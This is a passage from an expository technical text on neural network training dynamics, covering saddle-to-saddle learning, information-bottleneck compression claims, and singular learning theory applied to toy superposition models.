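While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2c/τ. Growth stops at u* = c/v, which is the ordinary regression slope. The full solution is the logistic curve

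u(t) = u* / [1 + (u*/u₀ − 1)e^(−2ct/τ)],

where u₀ is the starting value. Setting u to u*/2 gives the half-learning time:

t = (τ/2c) ln(u*/u₀ − 1).

Saxe and colleagues give this solution for v = 1. The version with v follows from their general equations.

In a larger network, the covariances between inputs and targets form a matrix. If the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated with variance 1, each singular value of this matrix is the covariance c of a separate feature, or mode, and again measures its strength. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode follows its own logistic curve independently of the others. If the initial weights are random, the modes compete for hidden units at first, which delays learning.

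Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations on artificial data with 32 input patterns. Each pattern was paired with 1,000 features that followed a branching tree, so patterns on nearby branches shared most of their features. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, and so did networks with tanh units. The researchers caution that the agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the task.

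### Two relations, two orders

We can now compare critical points with learning times, because both can be calculated from the same data. The two examples below each have two independent inputs, and each input is correlated with its own target. Both targets have variance 1, and both modes start at u₀ = 0.001. In the first example, both inputs also have variance 1. The second example changes only the variance of the second input, to 100.

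| Relation | Covariance c | Final strength u* | Critical β | Half-learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correlation 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.23 | 3.8τ |
| Second, correlation 0.5, input deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.2τ |
| Second, correlation 0.5, input deviation 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.4τ |

In the first example, the network learns the relations in the same order as their critical points. In the second, the critical points are the same, but the network learns the weaker relation first, in about a tenth of the time the stronger one takes. The learning order reverses once the second input's standard deviation exceeds about 1.53.

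Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that one-to-one transformations of variables don't change their mutual information, so changing the units of an input or a target leaves the IB problem the same. But the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the size of the input that the weight multiplies, so gradient descent changes the weights on larger inputs faster. The reversal occurs whether u₀ stays at 0.001 when the units change or is lowered to 0.0001 so that the network starts from the same function as before. With the lower u₀, the second relation is half learned at 0.6τ, still well before the first.

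Changing only the starting weights can also reverse the order in which the relations are learned. In the first example, if the strong relation starts at 0.000001 and the weak one at 0.01, the half-learning time is 7.6τ for the strong relation and 3.9τ for the weak one.

Whether there is a plateau depends on the network. With no hidden layer, the single weight obeys τ du/dt = c − vu and approaches its final value without delay. In the first example, both relations are then half learned at 0.69τ if the weights start from zero. The critical values of β are still 1.23 and 4, so they don't predict whether there is a plateau or the order in which the relations are learned.

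This comparison is derived from the two published solutions and is not reported in those papers. The closest published result is in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, where Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) give the jump times of a two-layer linear network as the initial weights shrink towards zero. When the input covariances are suitably compatible with the input-target covariances, as they are in both examples, each jump time is inversely proportional to the covariance c. They credit this result to Gidel and colleagues (2019). It agrees with the half-learning formula, in which ln(1/u₀) dominates the logarithm when u₀ is very small.

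### When the orders agree

If the inputs and targets are both whitened, the covariance of each mode equals its correlation. The half-learning time is then a function of the critical β:

t = (τ/2)√β ln(1/(u₀√β) − 1).

For β = 4 and u₀ = 0.001, this gives 6.2τ again. In this case the critical points correctly predict the number of modes and their order, if every mode starts equally small. They also predict the times once we know the step size and u₀. So the ordered path exists, but only for data in a particular form.

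Scaling each input separately to variance 1 isn't enough, because the inputs can still be correlated. If two such inputs have a correlation of 0.98, their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.98, but their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.02. A target that depends only on the difference could have a correlation near 1 with it, and therefore a critical β near 1, yet the network would learn the target slowly.

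Published experiments with noise-free targets show the disagreement. Kunin and colleagues trained linear networks on targets that were exact linear functions of the inputs. For such targets, all the critical points merge at β = 1, as they do for clean labels, but the networks learned one mode at a time. Saxe and colleagues' tree data also pair each input with a fixed target, and their network also learned the modes at different times.

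The compression theory based on the weight-size penalty discussed earlier gives the correct order of learning even where the critical β doesn't, provided the starting values are equal and very small. In a network with one hidden layer, the critical strength of this penalty is γ = c, for any input variance. In the second example the critical strengths are 0.9 and 5, and the mode that survives the stronger penalty is learned first. The orders match because the critical γ and the speed of learning both depend on how strongly the loss pulls a pair of small weights away from zero.

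### From saddle to saddle

The point with all weights at zero is a saddle, as in the two-weight example from the first section. Once the network has learned one mode but not the next, the weights for the learned mode are in balance and those for the next are still tiny, so the network is near another saddle. Saxe and colleagues use an earlier result that every stationary point in this kind of network is either a saddle or a global minimum. Training from small weights can therefore pass from one saddle to the next, with a plateau near each.

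A plateau ends abruptly because growth is exponential. In the first relation, u spends most of the plateau multiplying from a tiny value to a slightly less tiny one, and neither has a visible effect on the loss. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes about 2.2τ/c, or 2.4τ here, whatever the starting value. The plateau, on the other hand, lengthens as u₀ shrinks:

| Starting strength u₀ | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
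|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6τ | 3.8τ | 5.0τ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.4τ | 7.6τ | 8.8τ |
| 10⁻¹² | 14.1τ | 15.3τ | 16.5τ |

On a plot of the whole run, the rise in the last row looks much more sudden than the one in the first row, although both take the same number of steps. This isn't critical slowing down, because no tradeoff parameter is close to a critical value.

The number of visible jumps also depends on u₀, even with the same data and network. In the first example with u₀ = 0.001, the second relation reaches 10% of its final strength at 4.0τ, before the first has reached 90%, so the two rises merge and could be counted as a single drop in the loss. With u₀ = 10⁻¹², the second relation doesn't reach 10% until 24.7τ, and a clear plateau separates the two drops.

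A network with a single hidden unit can represent only one of the two relations, and the one it learns first may not be the one it ends with. In the second example, it first learns the weaker relation because that relation has a large covariance. This solution is a saddle, since the stronger relation would remove 0.81 of its target's variance and the weaker one removes only 0.25. If the initial weights contain a little of the stronger relation, the network slowly replaces the weaker relation with the stronger one, which has the lower critical β.

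### Predicting the drops in nonlinear networks

Kunin and colleagues extended the saddle-to-saddle account to networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), assumes squared error, very small random initial weights, and units that output zero when their input is zero. It also treats gradient descent as continuous, which is accurate only for small steps.

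AGF divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. It then alternates between two stages:

1. The active units stay fixed, and the remaining error on each example is the target minus their combined output. The utility of a dormant unit is the average product of its output and this error. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction of highest utility while its size slowly grows, at a rate that depends on the utility. The stage ends when one unit becomes large enough to affect the output.
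2. That unit joins the active ones, and together they reduce the loss until it stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error, and the method returns to the first stage.

The first stage determines how long each plateau lasts and which feature is learned next, and the second determines the size of the drop in loss. In a linear network, the utility of a well-aligned unit is half the covariance of the mode it aligns with, so c determines how fast learning proceeds.

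Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, AGF gives the correct sequence of saddles and jump times for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. Even in these networks, the number of jumps can differ from the number of features. One example with two inputs had three jumps, because the first coefficient grew, returned to zero and then grew again with the opposite sign.

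For fully connected linear networks with general inputs, they offer a conjecture that fits their simulations. It orders the learned modes by how much error each removes, but calculates the jump times from covariances. These two orders conflict in the second worked example, so the conjecture's order doesn't apply there. The mode equations show that the network learns the weaker relation first in that case.

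Their main nonlinear result concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. They represented each number by the same list of p values, rotated by that number of places. The network received the lists for a and b and had to output the list for a + b. Its hidden units squared their inputs.

Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the size of each wave's Fourier coefficient, m, measures its strength. The analysis predicts that the network learns the waves one at a time, strongest first. Learning a wave lowers the loss by m²/p. The minimum wait before the wave appears is proportional to 1/m³, other things being equal, so halving m makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

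The researchers tested this with 18 hidden units, p = 20 and a list made of three waves, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives drops of 5, 1.25 and 0.31. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and its training closely matched a numerical run of AGF from the same initial weights.

Predicting order and size requires only the data, but the timing prediction is weaker. The formula gives a minimum wait because it assumes that dormant units turn to the best direction instantly. Kunin and colleagues show that this assumption becomes accurate for linear networks as the initial weights shrink, but not for units like those in the addition network. The closer match in time came from simulating the dormant units from their actual initial weights. The mathematical analysis also assumes that a whole group of units activates at once, whereas AGF activates them one by one.

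Because a and b determine the answer exactly, the IB has only one critical point for this task and can't predict three drops. But AGF's ordering also depends on the list chosen to represent numbers. The usual list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all its waves are equally strong. The rule "strongest first" then doesn't determine which frequency comes first, and the order depends on the initial weights. The network trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, so the experiment doesn't show grokking, which requires examples kept out of training.

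### Deeper networks

Adding layers lengthens the plateau. If a linear network has three layers of weights that start equal, the product u of the three weights obeys

τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(c − vu).

Early growth is now slower than exponential. For the first relation, reducing u₀ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises the half-learning time from about 10τ to 110τ, compared with a rise from 3.8τ to 7.6τ for two layers. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.3τ. The jump therefore looks sharper in the deeper network, although the data and the IB's critical points are unchanged. Saxe and colleagues found other starting weights that let even very deep linear networks learn with only a finite delay, so depth doesn't always cause a long plateau.

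These calculations rely on initial weights that keep the modes separate. For deep nonlinear networks, researchers have proved only parts of the saddle-to-saddle picture. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Deep ReLU networks without biases are an example.

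They proved that if such a network starts close enough to a saddle where some hidden units have zero weights, it stays nearby for a long time, while those units' weights remain small but settle into a particular direction. This explains why training plateaus once the network has reached the saddle. Their earlier work identified the first saddle that a network approaches after leaving the origin.

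The network's path after it leaves a later saddle is less certain. In their experiments, the network approached another saddle with a similar structure, but they couldn't prove that it must. Kumar and Haupt list proofs of saddle-to-saddle learning for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. They describe the full course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

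AGF applies only to two-layer networks, and even there it hasn't been proved to match gradient descent in general. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves often aren't visibly stepwise. They suggest that many small transitions may add up to a smooth curve, but AGF may also not apply to networks with smooth loss curves. Large initial weights can remove the saddle-to-saddle pattern. Kumar and Haupt explain that the weights then stay close to their starting values throughout training, and the learning dynamics are linear.

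## The information plane and the claim that layers settle near critical points

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) conjectured that the best positions for the layers of an ordinary network, whose objective contains no compression term, lie just after critical points of the information bottleneck (IB). Two years later, Tishby and a colleague suggested that training moves layers to these positions.

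The debate that followed often conflated this claim with two others: that networks go through a compression phase, and that compression is why they generalise (perform well on unseen examples). Each of the three needs its own evidence, and most of the experiments address only the first two.

### Why layers might belong at critical points

Each layer computes its activity from the layer before it, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has lost. Both I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) therefore fall or stay level from the input to the output. Tishby and Zaslavsky compare each layer with the best IB representation at some β, using smaller values of β for deeper layers.

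Their argument for critical points starts from what a single sigmoid unit can do, which is to turn a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class y against class y′ are

ln[p(x|y)/p(x|y′)] + ln[p(y)/p(y′)].

If the inputs are independent within each class, the first term splits into a sum with one term per input, and for binary inputs a weighted sum gives exactly the right probability. Correlations between inputs within a class usually prevent this. For example, if the label records whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone carries any information about the label. No weighted sum of the two bits separates the classes, so the network needs a hidden layer.

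Tishby and Zaslavsky then connect these correlations to the IB. A critical value of β depends on the largest eigenvalue of the second-order correlations between X and Y that remain once the current representation is known. The condition β = 1/ρ² for image classifiers is of this type. They argue that second-order correlations with the same eigenvalues also cause linear separation to break down. A network would then need a new layer wherever the IB solution changes form. If several transitions are linearly independent, one layer could handle them together, as in the Gaussian IB.

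This argument is only a sketch, and the correspondence can't hold for every task. For example, suppose two tasks have the same input, a pair of random bits. In the first task the label copies the first bit, and in the second it indicates whether the bits differ. Both labels are flipped 20% of the time. Renaming the four inputs turns one task into the other, so both have the same IB curve and the same critical point, β = 2.78. But a single sigmoid unit can solve only the first task. The IB critical points depend on how X and Y are related, whereas linear separability also depends on how the inputs are encoded.

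### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed layers through training on a task with few enough inputs to list them all. Each input is 12 bits, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, so there are 4,096 patterns. The binary label depends only on properties of the pattern that rotation leaves unchanged. The label is almost free of noise, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. The networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh units, narrowing from 12 units to 2.

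To estimate information, the researchers divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. They treated the combination of bins that a layer's units' outputs fell into as Z. They plotted I(X;Z) against I(Y;Z) for each layer as training proceeded, a plot called the information plane. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different initial weights and training samples, and the layers followed very similar paths each time.

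In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the label information I(Y;Z) rose during the first few hundred epochs. I(X;Z) then fell over thousands of epochs, while the label information mostly continued to rise. With only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also reduced label information, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. Even in their account, compression is gradual rather than a sudden change during training.

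They attributed the compression to noise in gradient descent. At about epoch 350, the average gradient became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. From then on, they argued, the weights move almost at random among settings that fit the data, which erases details of the input. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so each further unit of compression multiplies the time needed by a constant factor. Splitting the compression among several layers should therefore save time. Networks with six hidden layers reached the full label information within 400 epochs, while those with one hidden layer hadn't come close after 10,000.

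### What the bins measured

The central objection is that I(X;Z) doesn't change in these networks unless someone bins the activity. A tanh unit's exact output determines its weighted sum, and a layer's exact activity almost always identifies the input. The true I(X;Z) in the 12-bit task is therefore 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs, it is usually infinite.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, show with a single unit how binning can create a rise and fall. The unit receives a Gaussian input X with variance 1 and outputs tanh(wX). With 30 bins, its measured information about X is:

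| Weight w | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

At w = 0.1, most outputs are near zero and fall into a few central bins. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all the bins. At larger weights the unit saturates (nearly all its outputs are close to −1 or 1), and the measured information approaches 1 bit. A network whose weights start small and grow during training will therefore show fitting followed by compression, although the true information is infinite at every weight in the table.

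A ReLU unit saturates on only one side. It outputs zero for all negative inputs, but its outputs for positive inputs spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original experiment, using 100 bins, I(X;Z) never fell in the ReLU layers. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the last layer did compress, but its units were sigmoids, which saturate on both sides. On MNIST, with an estimator that doesn't use bins, tanh networks again compressed and ReLU networks did not.

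Saxe and colleagues also tested whether gradient noise causes compression. Tanh networks still compressed when each gradient was computed from the whole training set, which removes the noise. The change in gradient noise also occurred in networks that never compressed. The theoretical argument is incomplete too, because random wandering makes the final weights vary between training runs but does not explain why the layers of any one trained network would lose information about their inputs.

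*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Goldfeld and colleagues, argues that the bins measure clustering rather than information. Suppose four inputs produce activities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85. Bins of width 0.1 separate them all, which gives 2 bits. If training moves the activities to 0.11, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.89, the same bins give 1 bit, although the four values are still different.

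Goldfeld and colleagues made the question meaningful by adding noise to the network's activity, so that I(X;Z) is finite and nearby activities are hard to tell apart. In these networks, I(X;Z) fell when the activities for inputs of the same class moved closer together. Activities clustered in the same way in networks without noise. The 2017 experiment therefore recorded a real change in the representation, but the change was geometric. *Compression Through Time* (2026) explains that a similar concentration around class averages late in training is known as neural collapse.

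### Better measurements, mixed results

Shwartz-Ziv (2022) replies in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the ReLU experiment used a poor measurement. Saxe and colleagues set the range of their bins by the largest activity in any layer at any time in training. ReLU activities vary greatly in size between layers and epochs, so a single set of bins can't suit them all.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the measurement to the network's activity. With this method, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and the average over 50 of them showed no distinct phases. Networks with several other activation functions that don't saturate on both sides, including ELU and Swish, did compress, though less than tanh networks. Compression sometimes came first, with or without a later fitting phase. These results contradict both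 the claim that only saturating units compress and the claim that every network fits first and compresses later.

Results for larger networks are mixed. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in convolutional image classifiers, even with tanh units. Shwartz-Ziv cites other experiments that did find one, including a study of large image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In another experiment he cites, ReLU networks on MNIST compressed only when training included a penalty on weight size. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a later study found both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. However, it also reports that a review of the field found that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.

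The cleanest test of the first claim uses networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 of these on four datasets. Binary activity makes I(X;Z) finite without artificial bins or noise, but estimating it still takes enough data. The true value for a layer of 20 binary units can be as high as 20 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 test examples can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 examples are enough for about ten binary units, and point out that earlier studies of binary and quantised networks often measured layers far beyond this limit.

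Every group of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its maximum. This doesn't confirm the original two phases, because the measure counts any fall from the maximum, even if I(X;Z) is rising again at the end. In the examples they plot, I(X;Z) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that the rise in ordinary networks comes from small initial weights, which put most activity into a few bins, as at w = 0.1 in the single-unit example.

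Late compression is therefore common but not universal. Whether and when it appears depends on the type of unit, the initial weights, any weight penalty and how researchers measure it.

### Compression and generalisation

There is a respectable theoretical reason to expect compression to help. Tishby and Zaslavsky use a bound on how far the information a representation carries about the label, as measured in a training sample, can exceed its true value. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where n is the number of training examples and K is the effective number of states of the representation, roughly 2^I(X;Z), with I(X;Z) measured in bits. Reducing I(X;Z) by one bit halves K, which tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

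However, a bound only limits how badly a compressed network can generalise, and doesn't imply that an uncompressed one will do worse. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves newer bounds of this kind and describes controlling I(X;Z) as one way to control performance, but not a necessary one.

Experiments have found both good generalisation and overfitting, with and without compression. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units on 100 examples. They added Gaussian noise to the hidden activity only when measuring I(X;Z), so that they could calculate it exactly. I(X;Z) didn't fall, but the network generalised well. Another linear network, in which I(X;Z) behaved similarly, overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the 12-bit patterns overfitted somewhat while they continued to compress.

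Invertible networks are a more striking counterexample. The input can be reconstructed from every layer, so they can't discard information before the final classification step, yet they have matched the best image classifiers of their time. Shwartz-Ziv responds that these networks may progressively separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the final step can discard the irrelevant part.

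In a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, Saxe and colleagues found that information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the total information about the input, I(X;Z), kept rising. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the kind of compression that a task requires.

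Nothnagel and Geiger compared I(X;Z) with accuracy at the end of training, across networks with different weight penalties. The rank correlation ranged from −0.76 in one MNIST design, where networks with more compressed layers were more accurate, to 0.86 in a Fashion-MNIST design (small pictures of clothing), where they were less accurate. One likely reason is that I(X;Z) falls both when a layer discards irrelevant details and when it fails to learn the task.

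### Do the layers sit at critical points?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that different layers ended up at different places in the information plane, and that gradient noise eventually decreased as they settled. They took this to suggest critical slowing down. If relaxation becomes very slow near transitions on the IB curve, layers should settle there. They write in their abstract that they "expect" this, but go further in their summary of results, writing that the layers "appear to lie close to critical points".

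Their quantitative test was of a different claim, that the layers lie on or near the IB curve:

1. Take a trained layer and compute p(z|x) and p(y|z) from its binned activity.
2. Put the layer's p(y|z) into the IB equations to get the assignment p(z|x) that would be optimal at each β.
3. Choose the β at which this assignment comes closest to the layer's own.
4. Compare the layer's position with the IB curve, whose slope at each point should be 1/β.

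The five layers were close to the curve, the slopes matched, and the fitted β decreased with depth. But the curve has an optimal representation for every β, so being near the curve is not evidence of being near a critical point. The fitted values also depend on the bins. Testing the conjecture would require calculating the critical values from the task alone, then checking whether the fitted values are closer to them than expected by chance.

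Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby don't report any critical values, although their task was unusually well suited to calculating them because they knew the probability of each label for all 4,096 patterns. Piran and colleagues derive the critical values by finding where a small change to an IB solution can sustain itself, but this doesn't show whether trained layers settle near those values. Wu and Fischer calculated critical points independently of the trained networks and compared the two, with the mixed success described earlier. But they included the IB tradeoff in their networks' training objective, so the results don't show where the layers of an ordinary network settle.

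The 12-bit task gives some reason to doubt that layers settle near critical points. Its input patterns fall into 64 groups under rotation, and all the patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. An optimal IB representation treats them identically, so it never carries more than log₂ 64 = 6 bits about X. In the networks with four or more hidden layers, the first hidden layer kept all of the information about the input, about 12 bits, so it can't have been at any IB optimum, including a critical point.

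The low label noise is a further difficulty. Because X carries 0.99 bits of information about the label, the constant representation becomes unstable by the time β reaches about 1.01. A representation that keeps only the more likely label has at least 0.95 bits of label information, so all later transitions together can add at most 0.04 bits. There may be critical points at higher β, but the representations on either side of them make nearly the same predictions. The 0.04-bit limit also means that a layer with 3 bits about X could be optimal only at β above about 50.

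The problem is worse when the labels are completely clean. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that every layer of an accurate network must then contain nearly all the label information, since later layers can't restore what an earlier one has lost. The layers therefore differ in how much they compress but hardly at all in I(Y;Z), so they can't occupy a series of points along a tradeoff between the two. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST networks, the last hidden layer ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, as if it kept little more than the digit. This is close to the IB optimum for clean labels, but that optimum is the same at every β above 1, so being close to it doesn't show that the layer is near the critical point.

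Slow training doesn't identify a critical point either, because it has at least two other explanations that don't involve a critical value of β. The diffusion argument implies that each unit of compression takes longer than the last. Saxe and colleagues add that saturated tanh units pass back very small gradients. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but 0.01 at an input of 3, so a saturated unit slows learning in the layers before it by a factor of about a hundred.

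The conjecture's status has changed little. The review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) lists the link between hidden layers and IB transitions as a prediction of the theory rather than a finding. In Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, the revised version of the 2017 paper no longer mentions critical points in its abstract, but its text still suggests that slowing near them determines where layers converge.

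## A small autoencoder whose features rearrange as polygons

Compression can also apply to a network's weights instead of its activity. For an autoencoder with only 18 adjustable numbers, Chen and colleagues calculated where such a tradeoff should switch from one solution to another as the tradeoff parameter, here the number of training examples, changes. They then compared these switches with jumps during training.

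### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass several features through a representation with fewer dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that can be absent or present to some degree. The network computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the input to Z = Wx, Wᵀ expands it again, and b is a list of biases. Each column of W is the direction in Z that represents one feature. Superposition means storing more features than Z has dimensions.

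Two dimensions can represent four features if the features' directions are unit vectors pointing right, up, left and down, and the biases are zero. When only the "right" feature is active, at 0.5, the outputs before ReLU are 0.5 for right, 0 for up and down, and −0.5 for left. ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. But if left and right are both active at 0.5, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

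Elhage and colleagues trained a small autoencoder to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These changes occur as the sparsity of the data varies, but the paper also reports sudden jumps during training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in large networks, back to this line of work.

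### The polygons and their losses

Chen and colleagues used six equally important features and two dimensions. Exactly one feature was active in each example, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They proved that several regular polygons are stationary points of the loss.

A network that ignores a feature adds 1/18 to the mean squared error, because the feature is active one time in six and its square averages 1/3 when active. With a positive bias, the network can instead always output the ignored feature's average value, 1/12, which lowers the error by 1/144.

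The hexagon stores all six features, but they interfere. A feature at full strength comes out as 1.13, and its two neighbours wrongly come out as 0.25. Even so, this costs less than ignoring a feature:

| Arrangement | Features stored | Loss | Exact complexity λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one inactive corner, constant guesses for two features | 3 | 0.153 | – | 4.1 |
| Square, constant guess for one feature | 4 | 0.104 | – | 5.8 |
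| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

### Complexity as a volume of weights

The complexity λ in the table (not the variance λ of earlier sections) is called the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can compute the same function. It measures how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume scales roughly as ε^λ.

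If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ = ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In the simplest cases, where the loss is quadratic, λ is therefore half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

The network has 12 entries in W and six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the column and bias of the ignored feature can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

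### When the preferred solution switches

The Bayesian posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to e^(−nL) times the prior, where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. The probability of a whole arrangement comes mostly from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of its minimum, and these fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL)n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

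F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The posterior prefers the arrangement with the lowest free energy. If a complex solution has a loss lower by ΔL and a learning coefficient higher by Δλ, the two have equal free energy when

n / ln n = Δλ / ΔL.

For a loss difference of 0.01 and a complexity difference of 2, the ratio is 200 and n is about 1,460. At n = 1,000, the complex solution lowers the loss term by 10 nats but raises the complexity term by 13.8 nats, so the simple solution is favoured. At n = 2,000, the changes are 20 and 15.2 nats, so the complex solution is favoured.

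Dividing the free energy by ln n gives λ + (n/ln n)L, which has the same form as rate plus β times distortion, with β = n/ln n. But rate measures the information that Z carries about an individual input, whereas λ measures how precisely the weights must be set.

These two kinds of complexity can change independently. In the pentagon, if the sixth column of W is zero, Z contains no information about the sixth feature's value. If the column is a short, nonzero vector, Z does contain that information, but the strongly negative bias keeps the corresponding output at zero. Both versions have the same loss and λ. Adding a constant guess for the sixth feature raises λ by 1.5 but puts no information about that feature into Z.

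### Testing the switch in the posterior

Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) notes that the original toy-model experiments used unlimited data, so they couldn't show the effect of dataset size, n. Chen and colleagues varied n and sampled weights from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their probability. They classified each sample by how many corners and how many positive biases it had.

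The pentagon and hexagon differ by 0.0206 in loss and 1.5 in λ, which puts the switch at about n = 445. The prior also matters because it favours small weights, and the hexagon's weights are larger. Including it moves the prediction to 601. In the samples, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700, in good agreement with the theory. (The paper defines the probability of an example using half the squared error, but uses the full squared error as L. With the half, the same calculation gives about 1,320, so the agreement depends on which version the sampler used.)

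The posterior shifts gradually from the pentagon to the hexagon as n increases. By the free-energy formula, the pentagon is about six times as probable as the hexagon at n = 500, and this ratio is reversed at n = 700. The formula is an approximation for large n. Below n = 400, many samples were too far from any known polygon to classify reliably. At n = 4,000, most of the sampler's chains rarely left their starting arrangement.

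### Jumps under gradient descent

For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues fixed n at 1,000. They started 30 runs near a square, with a little noise, to encourage them to pass through high-loss arrangements. About a quarter of the runs jumped from one arrangement to another.

In one run, the network stored three features, then four, then five, as the loss fell from 0.153 to 0.104 to 0.069. At every observed jump, including these, the loss fell and the estimated complexity rose. In 400 further runs that started from posterior samples for n = 100, the plateaus again occurred at the losses of known polygons.

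The same polygons therefore appear in the posterior and in training. This is expected, because both depend on the shape of the same loss function, and the plateaus could have been predicted from the stationary points without calculating λ. The jumps correspond less closely:

- At n = 1,000, the posterior strongly favours the hexagon over the pentagon, but no run jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon.
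- Training did jump from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. By the free-energy formula, the posterior prefers the second arrangement only above about n = 1,590.

Gradient descent can take any available path to a lower loss, whether or not n is large enough to justify the extra complexity. It can also miss a better solution if the path to it is difficult. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pentagon and hexagon may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the jump may be rare.

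They propose a link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training jumps from one arrangement to another, the posterior switches between the same two at some value of n. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching jump in training. Free-energy calculations supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed jumps. For those two, the posterior would switch at small n, where slight errors in λ or the prior change the result.

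This remains a conjecture, and the polygons are a fairly weak test of it. Storing another feature usually lowers the loss and leaves fewer weights free to vary, so a rise in complexity is unsurprising. A jump that lowered the loss, λ and the prior's penalty together would be a counterexample, because the posterior would give the later solution more weight at every n. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't predict when training will jump, because n stays fixed throughout a run.

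### Estimating the learning coefficient

Counting directions works only when the loss has a simple shape around the solution. For other networks, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a particular setting of the weights, along with an estimator that they applied to networks with up to 100 million parameters. It works as follows:

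1. Start at the weights of interest, w*, and record their loss.
2. Take many small gradient steps with added random noise, while a spring-like force pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. Average the loss along this walk, with the noise set so that the weights explore losses of about λ ln n / n above the minimum.
4. Subtract the loss at w*, multiply by n and divide by ln n.

If n = 5,000 and the average loss is 0.012 above the starting loss, the estimate is 5,000 × 0.012 / 8.52, or about 7. In a flat neighbourhood the loss rises only slightly, so the estimate is low.

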